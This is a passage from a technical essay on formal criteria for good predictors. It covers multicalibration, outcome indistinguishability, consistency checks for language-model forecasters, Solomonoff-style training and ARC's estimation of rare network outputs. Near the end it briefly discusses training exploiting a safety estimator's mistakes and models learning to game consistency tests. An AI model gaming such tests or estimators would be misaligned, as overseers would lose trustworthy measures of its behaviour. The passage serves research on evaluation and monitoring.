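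$$|\bar y(S,v)-v|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } S\in C \text{ and every } v,$$

apart from combinations of S and v that cover less than a share γ of the population.

The builder needs a list of groups and data about people and their outcomes. An *auditor*, usually a program, then looks for violations, and the builder corrects them:

1. Predict 0.5 for everyone.
2. Search for a group S and a prediction v that violate the condition.
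3. Replace v, for those people only, with the share of them for whom the event happened, rounded to the nearest multiple of α.
4. Repeat until the search finds no violation.

With α = 0.1, the lender needs only one correction. City applicants with a prediction of 0.5 repay 90% of the time, so the correction raises their prediction to 0.9. For everyone else, 0.5 is already right.

The loop must end because every correction lowers the average squared error of the predictions. This error starts at 0.25, since a prediction of 0.5 always misses by 0.5. A correction applies to at least a share γ of the population. It replaces a prediction that was more than α from the true share with one that is at most α/2 from it, so the average squared error falls by at least ¾γα². The number of corrections is therefore at most

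$$\frac{0.25}{\tfrac34\gamma\alpha^2}=\frac{1}{3\gamma\alpha^2}.$$

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this is 3,333, however many groups are on the list.

Auditing more groups requires more data, but not much more. Suppose an auditor has fresh data and wants all the averages for every group she checks to be accurate to within 0.05, with 99% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, she needs about 1,540 people for each average if she checks one group, and about 4,300 if she checks a million.

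The search takes most of the computation. With 1,000 groups and eleven possible predictions, the auditor has at most 11,000 averages to check in each round. But if the list contains every group definable by fifty yes-or-no attributes, each of which can be required, excluded or ignored, it has about 7 × 10²³ groups, too many to check one by one. The auditor must instead learn which combinations of attributes correlate with the predictor's errors, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

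The remaining guarantee holds whatever the true probabilities are, as long as the population stays the same, and the final predictor need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. But the guarantee does not cover small groups or groups missing from the list. If city applicants under 30 repay 99% of the time and older ones 81%, the lender's prediction of 0.9 is wrong for both, and an auditor whose list only separates city from country will not detect either error.

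### Outcome indistinguishability

An auditor can also use tests other than group averages. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), a *distinguisher* is a program A that receives a person i and an outcome, and answers 0 or 1. Sometimes the outcome is the real one, o*. At other times it is a simulated outcome õ, which the tester draws using the predictor's own probability p̃(i). The predictor passes if every distinguisher in a chosen class gives the answer 1 almost equally often in both cases:

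$$\bigl|\Pr[A(i,o^*;\tilde p)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o;\tilde p)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here the distinguisher A may also use the predictor p̃. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes a stricter setting in which distinguishers receive only the person and the outcome.

A distinguisher can detect violations of multicalibration, among other things. For example, a program could answer 1 only for city applicants who have a prediction of 0.7 and repay. With the lender's original predictions, these applicants make up 45% of the population when outcomes are real and 35% when they are simulated, so the program can tell real outcomes from simulated ones.

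The correction loop works here too. If a distinguisher finds a difference larger than ε, the builder can shift each prediction by up to ε in the direction that reduces the difference. This lowers the average squared distance from the true probabilities by at least ε², so at most 1/(4ε²) corrections are possible, or 2,500 for ε = 0.01.

At the extreme, the class of distinguishers contains every efficient program. *Outcome Indistinguishability* observes that even a very sceptical scientist could not use observation alone to refute a predictor that passes all of their tests. This standard resembles the logical induction criterion, with distinguishers in place of traders, and searching for a violation becomes impractical again.

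A well-chosen class of distinguishers can also provide something close to a regret bound. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) considers people who use the same predictions for different decisions. Let ℓ be one person's loss function, k_ℓ(p̃(x)) the best decision for her if the prediction p̃(x) is right, and c a rival rule for making decisions. The distinguisher calculates how much more the rival loses on outcome y:

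$$u(y,\tilde p(x),x)=\ell(y,c(x))-\ell(y,k_\ell(\tilde p(x))).$$

On simulated outcomes, the average of u cannot be negative, because k_ℓ makes the best decision for the probabilities used in the simulation. If the real average differs from the simulated one by at most ε, the rival can beat k_ℓ by at most ε in reality. A lender and an insurer could therefore share one predictor, and each would do nearly as well as the best rule in the chosen class. The guarantee covers only the loss functions and rival rules that the builder included.

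### A fixed list of trades

Unlike these tests, checking for a Dutch book doesn't require known outcomes. We can't score a forecast about 2028 yet, but we can check whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) turned this idea into a test for language models.

Their measure treats the model's probabilities as the prices of a market maker. A trader can move a probability from p to p′. She receives ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1−p′)/(1−p)) if it does not, and pays if the amount is negative. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The trader can move these to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gain one cent whether or not the event happens. The *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit she can guarantee. If the probabilities are a and b, it equals

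$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

Unlike the classical Dutch book condition, this measure is graded. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51 give a profit of about a hundredth of a cent, and Paleka and colleagues count a violation only when the profit is at least one cent. The measure also gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by the same amount as 0.5 and 0.6, but they allow a larger profit of 5.7 cents.

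Paleka and colleagues wrote ten checks of this kind. They collected 242 usable questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used 1,000 of the questions a language model wrote from news articles. All these questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. Another language model combined them into sets of logically related questions. The forecasters included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, some in versions that reasoned step by step. Most answered 5,000 sets each.

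The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's arbitrage score and its *Brier score*, the average squared error of its forecasts. A positive number means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass, which follows from the conditions themselves.

| Check | Condition on the probabilities | Market questions | News questions | Does 50% always pass? |
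|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P are equal | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is at most Q | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And | "P and Q" is within the limits that P and Q allow | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | "P or Q" is within the limits that P and Q allow | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| AndOr | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
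| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Cond | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| CondCond | The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| ExpEvidence | P equals its average over Q and not-Q | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

The checks on conditional probabilities were the best guide to accuracy. On the news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations with accuracy were the three that a forecaster fails by always answering 50%. This makes sense, because a check that a forecaster can pass without knowing anything is unlikely to measure its knowledge well.

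Some of the correlation may exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with error rates on a general knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined arbitrage score correlates with the Brier scores only slightly more strongly than the exam error rates do.

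Even models built for reasoning were often inconsistent in 2024. On the market questions, o1-mini violated the negation check 58% of the time. Newer systems have since replaced all these models, so the figures are evidence about the checks rather than about current forecasters.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve consistency directly. Their *ArbitrageForecaster* asks a model about an event and a related question, finds the prices that the trader would choose, and returns the new price for the event. If the model gives 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, *ArbitrageForecaster* returns about 0.45 for the event. They applied it to GPT-4o mini, using the negation, paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks, and repeated the procedure up to four levels deep.

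The corrected forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the procedure used, especially negation, but their accuracy and their consistency on other checks did not reliably improve. They may still fail even the check they were corrected for. If three successive paraphrases of a question have probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, averaging each probability with the next gives about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, which still disagree.

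Adding checks would make it harder to pass by accident, but a forecaster can be perfectly consistent without knowledge. It could treat all basic questions as independent coin tosses, assigning 0.5 to each event, 0.25 to "P and Q" and 0.75 to "P or Q". It would pass all ten checks on such questions and have a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecaster that always answers 50%.

### Training on random programs

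Solomonoff's criterion covers every program, and nobody can train a system on all of them. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues instead trained neural networks to predict the output of randomly drawn programs.

Training with log loss pushes the networks to predict as if they were weighing possible programs, even though they never saw the programs. Suppose three quarters of the training sequences contain only 0s, and the rest start with one 0 and continue with 1s. After the first 0, the forecast with the lowest average loss gives the next symbol a 75% chance of being 0. After 00, it gives another 0 a 100% chance. A Bayesian mixture of the two programs makes the same predictions.

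In general, if ξ is the mixture that generates the training sequences and ρ is the network's predictor, its expected log loss over sequences of n symbols is

$$\mathcal L_n(\rho)=H(\xi_{1:n})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}^n(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The first term is the unavoidable loss from the randomness of the data. The second, the *KL divergence*, is the extra loss from differences between ρ and ξ. It is zero only if they agree on every sequence that can occur, so a network that reached the minimum would make the same predictions as the mixture.

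Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote the programs in a simple language with seven instructions. They limited each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. These limits make the mixture computable, and raising them indefinitely would bring it closer to the universal semimeasure. Sampling instructions uniformly produced too many dull programs, so they used a different distribution, which raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They also proved that changing the distribution preserves universality without these limits, as long as the new distribution is computable, gives every finite program a positive probability, and makes ever longer programs ever less likely.

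They trained five kinds of network: transformers (the design behind most language models), simple recurrent networks, LSTMs (recurrent networks with a better memory), and recurrent networks with either a stack or a tape as extra memory. Each came in three sizes, and each training run used 64 million sequences.

Larger networks generally predicted the programs' output better. All the networks beat a bound that Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated from shortened versions of the programs, but the bound was loose. The researchers also trained networks on random sources in which each symbol depends on a limited and varying number of earlier ones, because an efficient algorithm can calculate the ideal Bayesian forecasts for this smaller class. The largest transformers matched the algorithm, and the largest LSTMs came close.

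Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, while LSTMs did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

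According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg concluded that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. But a mixture of programs with fixed limits on length and running time is computable, and its log loss is at most slightly higher than that of the best program in the class.

Shane Legg and Joel Veness had earlier used sampling to estimate the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, an agent's weighted expected reward over all computable environments. No program can compute the weights exactly, so they drew random programs in a fixed language, where shorter programs come up more often. They used each program as an environment for a limited time and averaged the agent's rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, 10,000 sampled environments give a standard error of at most 0.005. An environment that comes up once in a billion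 draws will almost certainly not be in the sample, so an agent could fail completely there without changing its estimated score. Like the measure itself, the estimate also depends on the choice of language.

### Good averages and rare failures

The equation for log loss assumes that training can reach the minimum, but real training stops short of it. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this research and emphasised imperfect training as an open problem. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, October 2026) solved part of that problem.

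Suppose a predictor's expected log loss is at most η bits above the minimum, and the training mixture gives an environment μ a weight of w. Li and Teng measure error by squaring the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next symbol and adding up all the rounds. They prove that in environment μ this error is at most about

$$1.10\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

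For an exact Bayesian mixture, only the logarithmic term matters. If w is one in a million, the mixture's total error is at most 13.8. But if η is 0.01 bits, the bound for the approximate predictor is about 11,000.

The second term reflects errors that can actually occur, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the first few symbols of a deterministic sequence of 0s and 1s have a probability of one in a million under the mixture. Suppose also that a predictor matches the mixture except after this beginning, when its next 10,000 forecasts are all 50%. Each altered forecast adds at most one bit of expected loss, and the beginning occurs in only one training sequence in a million, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. On this sequence, however, the predictor does no better than chance for 10,000 symbols. Li and Teng show that failures of this size are possible for infinitely many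 environments.

The extra squared error, averaged over environments weighted as in training, is at most η ln 2, or 0.007 in this example. A network can therefore do very well on tests drawn from the same distribution as its training data and still fail badly in a rare environment.

Builders can protect a rare family of environments by adding more sequences from it to the training data. Li and Teng's bound limits how much more error a trained predictor makes, on average across the family, than an ideal predictor for that family. If the family's sequences make up a tenth of the data and η is still 0.01, the bound is about 3.2, however rare the family was before. The bound again applies to the average, not to every member of the family, and someone must know in advance which families matter.

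Choosing a different universal machine can also loosen the bound. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to c bits, weights can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10, and this factor multiplies η in the bound.

These theorems describe the effects that training errors of a given size can have, but they don't establish how actual networks behave. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they report having checked and revised.

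### Beating random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that studies AI safety, narrowed a different kind of criterion. It wanted a formal account of heuristic arguments, which mathematicians use to estimate what they cannot prove. For example, about one in ln N numbers near N is prime. If n and n + 2 are prime roughly independently, both will be prime for about one in (ln N)² values of n near N, so there should be infinitely many twin primes. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, an ARC researcher, about a paper that set out the problem of formalising such reasoning.

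ARC hoped to find a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes a precisely defined quantity and some arguments about it and returns an estimate. One approach is to list properties the estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. But an algorithm that returns 0 for every quantity also has this property, so the list must include a measure of accuracy.

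In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes it as understanding neural networks well enough to estimate their average output better than random sampling can. The sampling method runs a network on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the results. ARC's estimator instead receives the network's weights θ, a short explanation π of the network's structure, and the tolerance ε. It must meet three requirements:

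1. Its running time is at most a constant multiple of the time that sampling takes.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error of sampling.
3. It is *mechanistic*, meaning roughly that it works from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

The possible advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. Suppose a dangerous output occurs only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the output is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

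In other cases, structure helps little. Suppose only the first ten bits of an input affect the output, and each of their 1,024 combinations gives 0 or 1 with no further pattern. With enough time for 512 runs, an estimator can use this structure to check half of the combinations and take 0.5 as the average for the rest. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. ARC therefore aims only to match sampling in general, and expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure.

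The first version of this principle allowed the explanation to contain the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring one explanation to work for many questions. The network receives a second input c, the context, and the estimator must match sampling on average over random choices of c.

Sampling meets the first two requirements, so only the requirement that an estimator be "mechanistic" excludes it, and ARC has not formally defined that word. Suppose a network has 100-bit inputs, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all of 100 tested inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. Without further explanation of the network's behavior, ARC's estimator should return 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is almost zero. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but someone still has to find it. A more demanding version of the principle therefore requires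 an algorithm that finds the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the network's training time.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made progress in specific cases. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about its earlier experiments, reports that methods using a model's internal workings beat naive sampling. Later theoretical work covered simpler networks with random weights. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, an algorithm can now estimate the average output of a basic multilayer network more efficiently than sampling, on average over random weights. The algorithm tracks the mean, variance and higher-order statistics of the signals from one layer to the next.

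Comparing an estimator with sampling that uses the same amount of compute gives researchers a number they can measure and improve, at least where a much longer sampling run can supply the right answer. But a good result for random weights is weak evidence that the estimator will work on a trained network, and the full principle still covers every architecture and set of weights. According to the same account, ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and it would regard continued failure on simple examples as a serious warning.

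ARC hopes eventually to train a model to lower its estimated probability of causing a catastrophe. The estimator would then be part of the loss function, so training could exploit the estimator's mistakes. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch a network's structure develop during training instead of analysing only the finished weights.

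### Simple traders and gradient descent

Garrabrant and colleagues ended their paper by proposing a practical version of logical induction. They suggested choosing a limited domain and a collection of traders that run in constant or linear time. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, would find approximately stable prices instead of LIA's exhaustive search. They left open whether the resulting algorithm would learn to respect logical patterns.

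It is unclear whether anyone has since run this experiment. Paleka and colleagues' ArbitrageForecaster also adjusts prices until a fixed set of trades stops being profitable, but its trades have no budgets and do not gain influence when they turn out to be right, so its disappointing results do not test the proposal.

One way to carry it out would be to reuse the price adjustment from LIA's MarketMaker, which adds each order to the price and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If T[φ] is the combined order for φ, gradient descent could lower

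$$\sum_\varphi\Bigl(P(\varphi)-\max\bigl(0,\min(1,\;P(\varphi)+T[\varphi])\bigr)\Bigr)^2.$$

A program can compute this loss when there are finitely many sentences. The loss varies by degree, and it is zero exactly when the adjustment leaves every price unchanged.

Suppose two traders trade shares of φ and its negation at prices p and q. The first orders 1 − p − q shares of each. The second uses the fact that sentences like φ are true 80% of the time, and orders (0.8 − p)/2 shares of φ. At prices of 0.50 and 0.50, the first makes no trade and the second buys 0.15 shares, so the loss is 0.0225. Gradient descent with small enough steps moves the prices to 0.80 and 0.20, where neither trader orders anything and the loss is zero. The prices then reflect both the logical rule that p + q = 1 and the statistical pattern, although each trader uses only one of them.

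Gradient descent may stop before the loss reaches zero when there are many traders whose orders depend on prices in complicated ways. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, but no known method finds them quickly in every case.

If the price search works well enough, a finite list of traders gives a much better guarantee than LIA does. Suppose there are 100 traders, none of whom can lose more than $1, and small errors in the prices let them gain less than $1 in total over all days. No trader can ever gain $100, because the other 99 can lose at most $99 between them. If one trader stakes its whole dollar at 50 cents a share, reinvests everything and is always right, its gain would exceed $100 on its seventh bet, so the market must correct the price before then. If a trader earns at least 10 cents from each full price swing between 40 and 60 cents, there can be fewer than 1,000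 such swings.

This bound follows from the same argument as the proof for LIA, but it applies only to the 100 traders on the list. Each property that Garrabrant and colleagues derived needs its own traders. For example, a sentence's price might still swing forever between 0.45 and 0.55 if no trader on the list profits from swings that small. The list must also match the domain, since a trader that detects patterns in arithmetic may be useless for sentences about computer programs.

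### Tests that training does not exhaust

A system trained on a fixed list of tests will probably learn ways of passing them that do not carry over to other tests. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency might learn to exploit their measure, and they suggest two remedies.

The first is to choose checks at random during training. If the builder keeps some of them out of training, those can support a statistical conclusion. For example, if a system passes 300 held-out checks drawn independently from a large collection, the builder can be 95% confident that it would fail at most about 1% of the collection. But this doesn't protect against a rare failure with serious consequences. A predictor like the one in Li and Teng's construction, which guesses blindly after a beginning that occurs once in a million sequences, would almost certainly pass all 300.

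The second remedy is to train an adversary to look for checks the system will fail, much as the auditor does in multicalibration. An adversary can find failures that random testing would almost never reach, but only if its search is good enough. An auditor with a list of 1,000 groups can check them all, so if it finds no failures, the predictor passes, up to sampling error. When a class is too large to search completely, the adversary may find no failures only because its search is too weak.
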